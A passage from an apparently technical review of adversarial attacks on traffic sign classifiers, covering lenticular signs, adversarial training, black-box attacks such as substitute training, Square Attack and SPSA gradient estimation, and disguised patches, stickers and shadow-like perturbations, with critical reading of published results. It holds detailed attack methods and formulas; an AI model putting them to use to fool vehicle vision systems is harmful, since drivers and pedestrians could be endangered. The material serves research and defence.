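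The researchers stuck three such signs to an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 metres away, at heights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 metres, which gave viewing angles of 8, 25 and 33 degrees. One sign read "speed limit 60" from the highest position and "no passing" from the two lower ones. The other two signs also changed between the highest and middle positions. The classifier identified the visible sign correctly in every photograph, with a confidence of 1.0. The angles fit the theory, since the angle from the highest position differs from the other two by 17 and 25 degrees, while those two differ by only 8.

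The experiment confirms the optics, but 1.9 metres is much too close for a road test. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest mounting the sign at the driver's eye level to keep the driver's viewing angle at zero. A camera 0.7 metres lower would view the sign at an angle of only 2 degrees from 20 metres away, and the angle would not reach 12.5 degrees until the car was about 3 metres away. Most windscreen cameras are much closer to the driver's eye level, so their angle would be even smaller. A sheet with a narrower range would work farther away, but the angle roughly doubles each time the distance halves, so any one sheet would meet the condition only over a stretch such as 20 to 10 metres.

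### What adversarial training covers

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data, so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their classifier to minimise

$$\alpha\,\ell(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\tilde{x},y)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss, $x$ is a genuine sign with class $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same image after an FGSM step of 0.3. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the original and altered images counted equally. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 98.5% to 96.37%. They then computed new attacks with full access to the defended network and tested them digitally.

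| Starting image | Success before the defence | Success after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | 85.71% | 11.42% | 13% |
| Blank discs | 29.44% | 6.67% | 23% |
| Genuine signs, high resolution | 54.34% | 2.53% | 5% |
| Genuine signs, GTSRB test images | 99.07% | 36.35% | 37% |

From the first three rows, Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution attacks get past this defence more easily than altered genuine signs do. Logos succeeded about four and a half times as often as the high-resolution signs. Logos and discs started with higher success rates, but this explains only part of the difference, because they also kept a larger share of their earlier success.

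But in the last row, which Sitawarin and colleagues report in an appendix, altered GTSRB images succeeded three times as often as logos against the same defended network. The comparison is not fair, because the attack on GTSRB images did not have to survive enlargement and shrinking, but it shows that the ranking depends on how the attack is applied. The samples are also small. The logo result is 16 successes from seven logos, and the disc result is 12 successes from three discs.

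There is still good reason to expect a gap for logos, because the defence teaches the network to give the right answer for images within a small distance of a genuine sign, and most logos are much farther away than that. A logo also has no correct class, because all 43 classes are traffic signs. To learn to reject logos, the network would need examples of other round objects and a class for "not a sign", or some other way to decline to answer. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test either.

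The adversarial training they tested was also fairly weak, because it used FGSM, which takes a single step. Their own attack takes up to 3,000 steps and about a minute per image, which made it too slow to use in training. They also tried training on the multi-step examples of Mądry and colleagues, but the network failed to learn from these with the enlarged training set. With the standard set it reached 96.2% accuracy, but it resisted attacks on the high-resolution signs less well than the FGSM-trained network.

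### Misread objects and misleading scenes

When it is unclear whether a false sign is an attack on the model, a useful test is to ask a person what they see in the same crop that the classifier receives. The classifier is wrong if it returns "stop" when the person sees a logo. If the person also sees a stop sign, the classification is correct, even if the sign has no authority over traffic.

By this test, a stop sign printed on a shirt does not fool the classifier, because the picture does show a stop sign and nobody could tell from the crop alone that it is on a shirt. The car may still stop when it shouldn't, but the fault lies in the rest of the system, which has failed to work out that the sign does not apply. The same is true of a stop sign on a billboard. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams et al., 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which a stop sign appeared for a split second in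 an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Someone deliberately deceived the car, but the camera software read the picture correctly.

Lenticular signs are similar to the shirt and the billboard, because a person looking from the camera's position would see the same sign as the classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that this is why adversarial training can't stop the attack.

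Nassi and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance device with a windscreen camera and a small display, on a printed lottery advertisement whose winning numbers looked much like speed limit signs. They changed a 35 to a 30, because the device did not recognise 35 km/h signs, and stuck the advertisement to the back of a car. A second car with the device followed the first around a closed car park. The device displayed a limit of 30 km/h and also one of 50 km/h, which came from a number they had not changed.

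Nassi and colleagues call the altered number undetectable to drivers, but a driver could read the 30 and would have no reason to take it for a speed limit. The advertisement contained no computed adversarial perturbation, and the 50 needed no alteration at all. In their earlier tests, the device accepted every sign they projected onto a screen in the wrong colours, as well as a sign projected onto the leaves of a tree. A person uses colour and surroundings to tell a lottery number from a speed limit, and the device apparently used neither. The attack therefore exploits a real weakness in the device's recognition. The device only informs the driver, so the experiment did not show a car changing speed.

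A classifier that reads a blank disc as a speed limit is clearly mistaken, since a person would see a blank disc, but the mistake isn't necessarily the result of an attack. Sitawarin and colleagues found that their classifier labelled plain coloured discs as signs with high confidence, although the label changed with the angle and the brightness. This weakens their argument that unaltered objects are harmless, because a confidence threshold would not reject these discs. The software would have to check whether the label stayed the same over several frames. An experimenter who counted any sign label as a successful attack could also report a high success rate for an unaltered disc. Sitawarin and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting only labels that match the attack's target class.

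Sitawarin and colleagues did not limit the strength of the colours inside the permitted shape of their custom signs. Inside a shape such as the circle, the program could in principle paint something that a person would also take for the target sign, in which case the classifier would be right. They did not ask people what they saw in the altered images, though they recommend such studies for choosing a better measure of visibility.

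The two kinds of error need different remedies. A better classifier could learn to reject blank discs and altered logos, but it could not distinguish a correctly drawn stop sign on a pole from one on a shirt using only a cropped image. The car would need other information, and Nassi and colleagues suggest a shared database of sign locations, machine-readable codes on genuine signs, or lidar to check that the sign is a solid object. They acknowledge that false position signals could defeat the first two, and that a solid counterfeit sign would pass the lidar check.

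## Attacks without access to the model

Eykholt, Chen, Sitawarin and their colleagues all had the weights of the networks they attacked, so they could compute gradients. Someone attacking a commercially sold car doesn't have the weights, because carmakers keep their networks secret. At best, the attacker can show images to the system and observe its outputs. Attacks without access to the weights are called black-box attacks, and the conditions for them vary widely.

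A score-based attacker sees the probability or score of every class. If a small change lowers "stop" from 95% to 93%, the attacker knows that it helped, although the label is still "stop". A label-only attacker sees just the winning class and can't measure progress until that class changes. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) calls the label-only setting the most challenging black-box setting. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Woitschek and Schneider, 2023) describes it as the realistic one for traffic signs, because the systems in cars show the user only the top class. Other attackers send no queries. They compute the perturbation on their own model, called a surrogate or substitute, and rely on it transferring to the target model.

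### Training a substitute

A perturbation transfers when it pushes an image across a class boundary in both networks. This is often unreliable, as the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues showed. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, improved the odds by training the substitute to imitate its target. Their attacker sees only labels and works in five steps:

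1. Collect a small set of images of the kind that the target classifies.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute, such as a convolutional network.
3. Send every image in the set to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the substitute on these labels.
5. Create a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set and return to step 3.

The new images in the last step come from

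$$S_{\rho+1}=\left\{x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\right) : x\in S_\rho\right\}\cup S_\rho$$

Here $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, $\tilde O(x)$ is the target's label for image $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]$ is the gradient of the substitute's output for that label. Each new image is therefore a small step of size $\lambda$ from an old one, in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly. The target's labels for these images help the attacker correct the substitute's class boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, their substitutes failed to learn.

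For its traffic sign experiment, "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" used a target network trained on 35,000 GTSRB images. Two substitute networks started with 1,000 images each and a third with 500, all from the GTSRB test set, and each set doubled in every one of six rounds. The paper doesn't state how many queries this took, but it counts $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries for $n$ starting images and $\rho$ rounds. Six rounds would take 32,000 queries from 500 images and 64,000 from 1,000. The larger number is nearly twice the size of the target's training set, although the attacker needs only 1,000 real photographs.

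The substitutes were poor classifiers, with 71.42% accuracy when training started from 1,000 images and 60.12% when it started from 500. Papernot and colleagues altered test images using FGSM with a step of 0.3, and more than 98.98% of the altered images fooled the substitutes. The target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of them, depending on the substitute. Images computed on the least accurate substitute transferred at least as well as the others. A substitute evidently doesn't need to classify accurately as long as its gradients point in roughly the same direction as the target's, and Papernot and colleagues found that the two sets of gradients were correlated.

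They describe the altered signs as hard for people to tell from the originals. The step of 0.3 would be very noticeable on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, but they had rescaled the images by their standard deviation, so the real change was probably smaller. The attack was also untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counted as a success. This makes transfer much easier, as the detector tests by Jia and colleagues showed.

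An attacker can reduce the number of queries by extending only a random selection of images in the later rounds. This and a change to the step rule cut the queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon from 6,400 to 2,000, while the misclassification rate fell only from 96.78% to 95.68%. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can use it for any number of signs without another query. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, which repeated the substitute training on GTSRB in 2020, points out that an attacker therefore needs only brief access to the target.

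Attackers can also use substitutes to defeat defences that work by flattening the target's gradients. Papernot and colleagues applied defensive distillation to a digit classifier. FGSM failed when they computed it directly on the defended network, but the network misclassified the images when they computed FGSM on an undefended substitute.

Papernot and colleagues tested their attack on traffic signs by altering image files, and they write that an attack on a car would require changing the physical sign to match the altered image. The survey by Pavlitska and colleagues marks the attack as tested in the real world, which is wrong for traffic signs. The mark may come from the abstract of the Papernot paper, which uses "real-world" for a test on MetaMind, an online service that hosted a digit classifier.

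### Random squares

An attacker who sees class scores can search for a perturbation directly, without a substitute. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do this by trial and error. Their program changes the colour of a randomly placed square in the image, queries the model and keeps the change only if it reduces

$$L = f_y(\hat x)-\max_{k\neq y} f_k(\hat x)$$

This is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class, where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $\hat x$ is the altered image.

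Suppose a classifier scores a stop sign at 8 for "stop", 5 for "speed limit 45" and 4 for "yield", so "stop" leads by 3. After the program changes one square, the scores are 7.4, 5.1 and 5.6. "Yield" now has the second-highest score, and the lead has fallen to 1.8, so the program keeps the change. Changing the next square gives scores of 7.0, 4.9 and 4.6. The score for "stop" has fallen again, but the lead has grown to 2.1, so the program discards this change and tries another. Each attempt takes one query, and the program continues until the lead drops below zero, when the classifier's label is no longer "stop".

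The version that limits the change to each pixel starts with random vertical stripes one pixel wide and always uses the maximum permitted change. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a sign image of 32 by 32 pixels, the published settings would make them 7 pixels wide at first, 5 pixels wide after 10 queries and 1 pixel wide after 2,000. Squares work well because convolutional filters are small squares, and a square patch covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On the network ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when the same number of changed pixels were scattered at random.

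SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), also works by trial and error. As *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) explains, the program picks a direction in which to change the image and takes a small step. If the probability of the correct class falls, the program keeps the step. Otherwise, it tries the opposite one. In the simplest version, a direction is a single pixel. SimBA-DCT instead uses smooth wave patterns across the image, since low-frequency changes are more likely to fool a network.

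Andriushchenko and colleagues compared SimBA-DCT with Square Attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of general images. They allowed each attack up to 10,000 queries and the same total change per photograph, and counted any wrong class as a success.

| Network | Success, SimBA-DCT | Success, Square Attack | Average queries, SimBA-DCT | Average queries, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
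| Inception v3 | 64.5% | 92.9% | 651 | 1,100 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.3% | 99.3% | 582 | 616 |
| VGG-16 | 92.1% | 99.2% | 452 | 377 |

On photographs where SimBA-DCT, Square Attack and one other method all succeeded, Square Attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA-DCT, for example 352 compared with 647 on Inception v3. SimBA-DCT's overall average is lower on two of the networks, but each attack's average covers only the photographs on which it succeeded, and Square Attack also succeeded on many difficult ones that took more queries.

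Li, Xu and colleagues adapted the method to traffic signs in 2021 under the name "adaptive square attack". According to the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues, it builds on the random squares of the original and was used against CNN-STN trained on GTSRB. The survey lists SimBA-DCT and the original Square Attack alongside it and classes the work as targeted and purely digital. The survey gives no query counts or success rates for the attack, so we can't tell from the ImageNet figures above how much the adaptation improved results on signs.

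*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports success rates of up to 98% in making a classifier read a German priority road sign as a chosen class, with about 300 queries on average. Starting from a yield sign, the best rate was 85%, with about 500 queries. Both counts are far below the tens of thousands of queries needed for a substitute model. However, Square Attack and SimBA must be rerun for every new image, and neither is designed to find a pattern that still works when the distance or angle changes. An attack on a road sign needs one pattern that works in all views, which takes many more queries to find.

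### Estimating the gradient

Woitschek and Schneider, who work for the car parts maker ZF, set out to compute such a pattern with black-box access. They first presented the work in 2021. Their method starts from the RP2 objective and averages over random views, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). The only thing an attacker without the weights lacks is the gradient, so they estimated it by simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA):

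$$g\approx\frac{1}{2s\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{L\left(f(x'+\alpha\xi_i),y^*\right)-L\left(f(x'-\alpha\xi_i),y^*\right)}{\xi_i}$$

Each $\xi_i$ is a noise image in which every number is randomly +1 or −1. The program queries the model $f$ twice, once with a little of this noise added to the altered sign $x'$ and once with the same noise subtracted. The difference between the two losses shows whether adding the noise brings the model closer to predicting the target class $y^*$. The strength of the noise is $\alpha$, and $s$ is the number of noise images.

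In a two-pixel image whose true gradient is (3, −1), noise of (1, 1) raises both pixels, and the loss changes at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2. Dividing this rate by each pixel's noise gives a first estimate of (2, 2). With noise of (1, −1), the rate is 3 + 1 = 4, and the estimate is (4, −4). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient, (3, −1). A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers instead of two, so the errors take far more samples to cancel out.

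Computing the loss requires class probabilities. For an attacker who sees only labels, Woitschek and Schneider replaced it with the share of $h$ noisy copies of the image to which the model does not give the wanted label. If the wanted label is "speed limit 60" and the model gives it to 20 of 50 copies, the loss is 0.6. If no copy gets the wanted label, the loss is the same in every direction and the method fails, so the attacker may have to start with strong noise.

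This takes a very large number of queries. With 2,000 noise images, each estimate of the gradient takes 4,000 queries if the model returns probabilities, and 200,000 if every loss value needs 50 noisy copies. Woitschek and Schneider do not report the total, but showing 200,000 images to a real camera at one per second would take more than two days for a single step.

Their alternative was model stealing, using a variant of Papernot and colleagues' substitute training that creates the new images with multi-step PGD. They started from ten GTSRB images per class, or from photographs of everyday objects, and trained copies of the target model, CNN-STN, with different architectures. CNN-STN classified more than 99.9% of the GTSRB test images correctly. The attack aimed to make CNN-STN classify a stop sign as "speed limit 60".

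Woitschek and Schneider tested each altered sign in 1,000 random combinations of rotation, perspective, colour, size and background noise. The table shows how often the classifier returned the target class. The last column gives the results when the objective included extra terms that favour smooth and printable patterns.

| Method | What the attacker sees | Unlimited pattern | Limited pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
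| Exact gradient | Everything | 98.2% | 76.4% |
| SPSA, 2,000 noise images | Probabilities | 92.7% | 65.6% |
| SPSA, 2,000 noise images, 50 copies | Labels | 90.6% | 61.2% |
| Stolen copy with the target's architecture | Labels | 95.8% | 70.6% |
| Stolen copy with another architecture, from everyday photographs | Labels | 94.8% | 56.3% |

Stealing the model worked at least as well as estimating the gradient for the unlimited pattern, even when the attacker started without any photographs of traffic signs. With the same architecture (VGG11), everyday photographs led to better transfer than GTSRB images (90.8%), although the copy was less accurate. Woitschek and Schneider suggest that this copy happened to learn the "speed limit 60" class especially well. In the limited test, stealing was the weakest method in the table. The best copy had the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker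 usually wouldn't know.

Woitschek and Schneider also placed plain black rectangles by hand over the areas that the limited patterns covered. The classifier returned the target class in 46.9% of views, well below the rate for the computed patterns. But it recognised the stop sign in only 18.9% of views, almost the same as the 18.1% for the limited pattern computed with the exact gradient. An attacker who only wanted to stop the classifier from reading the sign would have gained almost nothing from computing the pattern. They didn't test rectangles in random places, so covering part of the sign may account for some of the effect.

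### A physical attack without a physical sign

Woitschek and Schneider tested their attacks only in simulation, although they call them physical in their title and write in their abstract of perturbations "applied in the physical environment". They computed all 1,000 views of each sign from a clean picture, using what they call in their conclusion "synthetic transformations, which simulate changing environmental conditions". They did not print a sign or use a camera. Pavlitska and colleagues place the work in a "real-world attack setting", but they correctly note that it included no real-world evaluation and leave the real-world column of their table blank.

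The simulation was also favourable to the attacker. It used the same set of transformations that was used to compute the pattern, so it could not reveal the effect of anything the set left out, such as a printer's colour errors. The unlimited patterns had no mask to confine them to the face of the sign, and no penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The results therefore show that limited access reduces the attack's success by only a few percentage points in a simulation with unlimited patterns and unlimited queries, but not that the patterns would work on a road.

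Other researchers have used queries to design perturbations that are easier to produce physically. Zhong and colleagues (2022) used queries to choose the shape of shadows, and Wei, Guo and Yu (2023) used them to choose where to place stickers.

### White-box for one model, black-box for another

A common experiment falls between the two categories. Researchers compute a perturbation with full access to one model and then test the result on another. The survey's own table labels such experiments in three different ways:

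| Attack | Computed on | Also tested on | Survey's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Faster R-CNN | Seven other detectors | White-box |
| DARTS | Multi-scale classifier | A second classifier | White-box and black-box |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | Four other detectors and a car | Black-box |

The terms white-box and black-box apply to each result rather than to the attack as a whole. A perturbation is white-box for the model on which the researchers computed it and black-box for any model they only tested it on. Jia and colleagues' 92.9% success rate in making YOLOv5 misclassify 40 as 60 is therefore a white-box result, while the much lower rates for the same sign on the four other detectors are black-box results. A reader who sees only the survey's label could easily mistake 92.9% for the success rate of an attacker without access to the model.

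A black-box result is also stronger evidence if the second model has little in common with the first. In DARTS and in the tests by Jia and colleagues, the researchers trained both models on the same images. An attacker can't assume that a carmaker trained its network on those images too, although *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs of this kind fooled one commercial system.

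The term "black-box" leaves out much of what a reader needs to know about even a single result. Papernot and colleagues use it for an attacker who may send 64,000 queries and sees only labels. Andriushchenko and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees scores, and regard already having a similar model as a more permissive assumption. The survey lists the public-attention attack of Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2023) as black-box, untargeted and not tested in the real world. The attack is attention-based, so it presumably concentrates the change on the parts of a sign that most influence a network's answer. Its targets were CNN-STN and MCDNN, a committee of networks, both trained on GTSRB. The survey's entry does not state whether the attacker queried these targets or relied on transfer from other models, or how often the attack succeeded.

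## Stickers and patterns made to look harmless

Drivers can see a printed pattern on a road sign as well as cameras can, so many researchers claim that their stickers or patches are inconspicuous. However, they use the word in different senses and have rarely asked people what they notice.

### Three meanings of "inconspicuous"

A perturbation is inconspicuous in the narrowest sense if it changes the pixels so little that people can't tell the altered image from the original. Researchers usually measure the size of the change with a norm such as $L_2$.

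In a looser sense, even a large change can look harmless if it looks natural, such as a scrawl, a shadow or a band of colour that matches the sign. Researchers try to measure how natural the changes look by using similarity scores designed to imitate human vision, or by training a second network to spot the altered images.

An attack can also be inconspicuous if people notice the change, such as a sticker, but ignore it and still read the sign correctly. The graffiti-shaped masks of RP2 rely on this. No formula can measure this kind of inconspicuousness, because it depends on how people react.

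Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* why norms are a poor guide even to whether people will notice a change. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is hardly visible but usually gives a large norm, because pixel values change along every edge. Two images can be at the same $L_2$ distance from an original, yet one looks almost untouched and the other badly damaged. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

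### Patches that imitate scrawls

*Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack designed to look like the scrawls and stickers found on traffic signs in many old cities. The program, PS-GAN, takes an ordinary scrawl from QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million simple drawings, and redraws it so that it fools a sign classifier.

PS-GAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ redraws the scrawl, while the discriminator $D$ tries to tell signs with a redrawn scrawl from clean ones. The attacked classifier also takes part in the training, whose objective is

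$$\min_G\max_D\ \ L_{GAN}+\lambda L_{patch}+\gamma L_{adv}$$

$L_{GAN}$ measures how well the discriminator distinguishes the two kinds of sign. $L_{patch}$ is the squared difference between the redrawn scrawl and the original, which keeps the result recognisable as a scrawl. $L_{adv}$ is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class, so minimising it pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer.

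To decide where the scrawl goes, Liu and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image most influence a network's answer. Each filter $k$ in a convolutional layer produces a map $A^k$ of its responses across the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average influence on the score $y^c$ of class $c$ and adds the maps together:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

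Here $u$ and $v$ are the height and width of the map, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. If the classifier's output depends mainly on the digits of a speed limit sign, the combined map is brightest at the digits, and the program places the scrawl over them.

Liu and colleagues checked this by training the attack separately at each of 64 fixed positions until it succeeded half the time. The positions where the scrawl needed the least change matched the bright areas of the map. They call the match perfect but show it only in a pair of pictures.

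PS-GAN was tested on 20 classes of GTSRB, with images enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels and scrawls of 16 by 16 pixels, which covered about 1.5% of each image. The table shows how many signs a small convolutional network still classified correctly.

| Patch on the sign | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.5% |
| Ordinary scrawl | 85.6% |
| PS-GAN scrawl | 12.5% |
| PS-GAN scrawl, allowed to change more | 1.5% |
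| Patch made with the method of Brown and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Patch made with LaVAN, a similar method from 2018 | 3.1% |

The ordinary scrawls lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, so nearly all of the effect comes from the computed changes. The table also shows that scrawls made to look natural fooled the network less often. When Liu and colleagues kept the scrawls close to the originals, the network read about eight times as many signs correctly as when they relaxed this limit.

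PS-GAN needs access to the attacked classifier only during training. It then produces each patch in about a tenth of a second, while the other two methods take a minute or more. The patches also transferred to other networks, whose accuracy fell to between 1.6% and 37.5%. Liu and colleagues report using 640 images for these transfer tests, but nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the samples were smaller.

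For a physical test, they printed four patches, stuck them on a real "speed limit 20" sign and photographed it from 1, 3 and 5 metres at angles of up to 30 degrees. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2% on average. They report taking 64 photographs of the clean sign, but no whole number out of 64 gives 86.7%. The figure would fit 13 out of 15, with one result for each combination of distance and angle.

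### What observers noticed

Liu and colleagues write that the changes are "inapparent to human beings", but they did not test this on anyone. In the supplement to *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, they propose that the definition of an adversarial example should account for how well a change fits its surroundings, instead of relying on small pixel differences.

Their scrawls did badly by that standard in the one test with human observers. Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, put patches from three methods in the same places on the same pictures. They included the untouched pictures too, and asked people to mark every image in which they detected a synthetic patch. The results come from 102 answer sheets.

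| Image | Share marked as containing a patch |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 12.15% |
| With a patch by Luo and colleagues | 36.96% |
| With a PS-GAN patch | 89.90% |
| With a patch made with the method of Brown and colleagues | 93.63% |

People noticed the PS-GAN patches almost as often as those of Brown and colleagues, who had made no attempt to hide theirs. Even the best patches raised suspicion three times as often as untouched images.

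The test has weaknesses as evidence about road signs. Luo and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, and their attack experiments used general photographs from ImageNet, including cats, trucks and street signs. If they showed observers similar pictures, the scrawls may have looked more out of place than they would on a sign. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) is also critical of the PS-GAN patches, calling them less realistic than real scrawls, but it too proposes a competing method.

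Luo and colleagues also asked people to look for patches, which drivers don't do. Their results are evidence against the claim that PS-GAN patches look natural. But a driver might notice a scrawl every time and ignore it, and the results don't measure how often that would happen.

### Changes that resemble shadows

In *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to make a less obvious version of RP2. RP2's mask marks each pixel as either changeable or fixed, which produces blocks with hard edges. Someone also has to tidy the computed mask by hand into shapes suitable for stickers. Yang and colleagues replaced the mask with a soft map whose values vary between 0 and 1, so the perturbation fades in and out like a shadow.

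They obtain the map from a separate 92-layer network with built-in attention. Each attention module multiplies the network's features by $1+M$, where $M$ is a learned mask with values between 0 and 1. The mask strengthens the areas that help classification without erasing the rest. After training, Yang and colleagues take the output of the last module for every image of a class and keep the one closest to the average. They enlarge this map to the size of the sign image and minimise

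$$\lambda\,\|A_t\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\left(f_\theta(x_i+A_t\cdot\delta),\,y^*\right)$$

This is close to the RP2 objective, except that it uses the soft map $A_t$ and omits the printability score. A pixel where the map has a value of 0.5 receives half the computed change. The map belongs to the target class, so to turn a stop sign into "speed limit 45", the program concentrates on the areas that matter for recognising a speed limit sign.

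Yang and colleagues attacked a network with three convolutional layers. They had trained it on the 26 most common LISA classes, and it reached 94.1% accuracy. They computed one perturbation from 80% of the images of a sign type and added it to the other 20%. They also added these perturbations to German signs from GTSRB. The table gives the share of signs read correctly before the attack that the network then read as the target class.

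| Attack | Images | RP2 | Targeted attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop as "speed limit 45" | 364 from LISA | 91.8% | 100% |
| Pedestrian crossing as "speed limit 65" | 217 from LISA | 88.9% | 99.1% |
| Stop as "speed limit 45" | 240 from GTSRB | 53.8% | 86.7% |
| Pedestrian crossing as "speed limit 65" | 60 from GTSRB | 18.3% | 36.7% |

The LISA split was random, so other frames of the same physical signs probably contributed to the near-perfect scores. The German stop signs are a harder test, and the soft map's advantage over RP2 was much larger on them. German pedestrian crossing signs differ from American ones in shape and colour, which explains the low rates in the last row.

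The perturbation was also smaller, with an $L_2$ norm of 7.62 for the stop sign compared with 10.81 for RP2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a norm of 7.62 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values would shift each by about 0.14, or 35 of 255 levels. People can easily see a change of that size, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that drivers would take it for graffiti or the shadow of a tree, and show photographs of real signs with similar shadows. They did not ask any drivers, so their measurements support only the claim that the change is smaller than RP2's.

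They also printed both kinds of pattern on cardboard and took at least ten photographs in each of three outdoor scenes and one indoor scene, from 1 to 15 metres away. Both attacks succeeded every time from straight ahead but did worse at angles of 20 or 29 degrees. The soft pattern did clearly better than RP2 only under a cloudy sky, so its large advantage on the German images mostly disappeared in print.

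### Ordinary stickers in chosen places

A sticker doesn't have to imitate damage or shadow if people are used to seeing stickers on signs. In *Adversarial Sticker* (2021, published in a journal in 2023), Wei, Guo and Yu use a real, colourful sticker instead of a computed pattern and search only for the position and angle at which it causes an error. Small errors in colour can ruin a computed pattern, but position and angle are much easier to reproduce on a physical object. The attack therefore omits the printability score and the averaging over random views that other attacks need.

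Their untargeted version solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ f\left(g(x;s,\theta),\,\hat t\right)$$

where $s$ is the sticker, $\theta$ its position and angle, and $g$ the function that pastes it onto the image $x$. The model $f$ returns the probability of the correct label $\hat t$, which makes this a score-based black-box attack.

Wei and colleagues developed the method on face recognition, where the sticker must not cover the eyes or the mouth. These forbidden areas leave gaps in the search space, so gradient methods are unsuitable. Their program instead starts with a random set of placements. In each round it creates new ones by combining existing placements and by trying positions close to the best ones, and it keeps a new placement if it works better than the one it would replace. When a wrong label's score gets close to the correct label's, the program switches to raising the score of that wrong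 label.

Searching near good positions makes sense because successful positions form clusters. Wei and colleagues tried the sticker in every permitted position on 2,000 faces from two datasets. Among the faces on which it could cause an error, the successful positions were clustered on 96.5% in one dataset and 97.8% in the other.

Their best physical result, an error in 98.46% of video frames, also comes from face recognition. They extended the method to traffic signs and report that it generalises well, but the figure for faces doesn't show how often the attack succeeds on signs. A sign is flat, so the attack doesn't need the program's correction for the curve of a face, but a sign also has large plain areas where a sticker may not hide anything the classifier uses.

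*Adversarial Universal Stickers* simplified the idea further in 2025 by using plain black or white stickers in the same place on every sign. An attack with stickers this simple is hard to distinguish from ordinary obstruction. In the simulation by Woitschek and Schneider, black rectangles stopped the classifier from recognising a stop sign about as often as a computed pattern did.

### Patches along the edge of a sign

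A patch placed where the classifier's attention is greatest often covers the number or arrow that drivers also look at. Ji, Hu and colleagues argue in *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025) that this makes patches easy to notice. Their patch, the most recent attempt at an inconspicuous one, alters only a narrow ring around the sign's edge and leaves the middle alone.

A segmentation program traces the sign's outline. The ring follows it with a width of 4% of the image's shorter side, or about 5 pixels in their images of 128 by 128, and covers less than 10% of the picture on average. A generator network fills the ring, starting from textures sampled from the same part of the original sign. Its training minimises

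$$L_{adv}+\lambda_1 L_{color}+g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2 L_{texture},\qquad g(\Delta E)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tau-\Delta E)}}$$

$L_{adv}$ is the logit of the correct class, averaged over four random views, so any wrong answer counts as a success. The other two terms penalise colours and textures that don't match the surroundings. $\Delta E$ is the distance in LAB colour space between the average colours of the patch and its surroundings. The function $g$ delays the texture term until the colours are close. With the published settings of $k=4$ and $\tau=12$, $g$ is about 0.02 when $\Delta E$ is 13 and 0.98 when it is 11.

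A threshold of 12 is generous, since people clearly notice differences from 10 upwards on the scale cited by Ji and colleagues. They chose 12 because a lower threshold would have reduced the success rate. Averaging can also hide contrasts within the patch, as light and dark areas may cancel out.

They tested the attack on 265 images of 53 sign types from TSRD, a Chinese dataset, using only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. The highest success rates during 100 rounds of training were 92.0% on MobileNetV3, 89.2% on ResNet18, 84.1% on GTSRB-CNN and 80.1% on ResNet50. The lowest were between 31% and 52%, so the rate from a round chosen in advance could have been much lower than the maximum.

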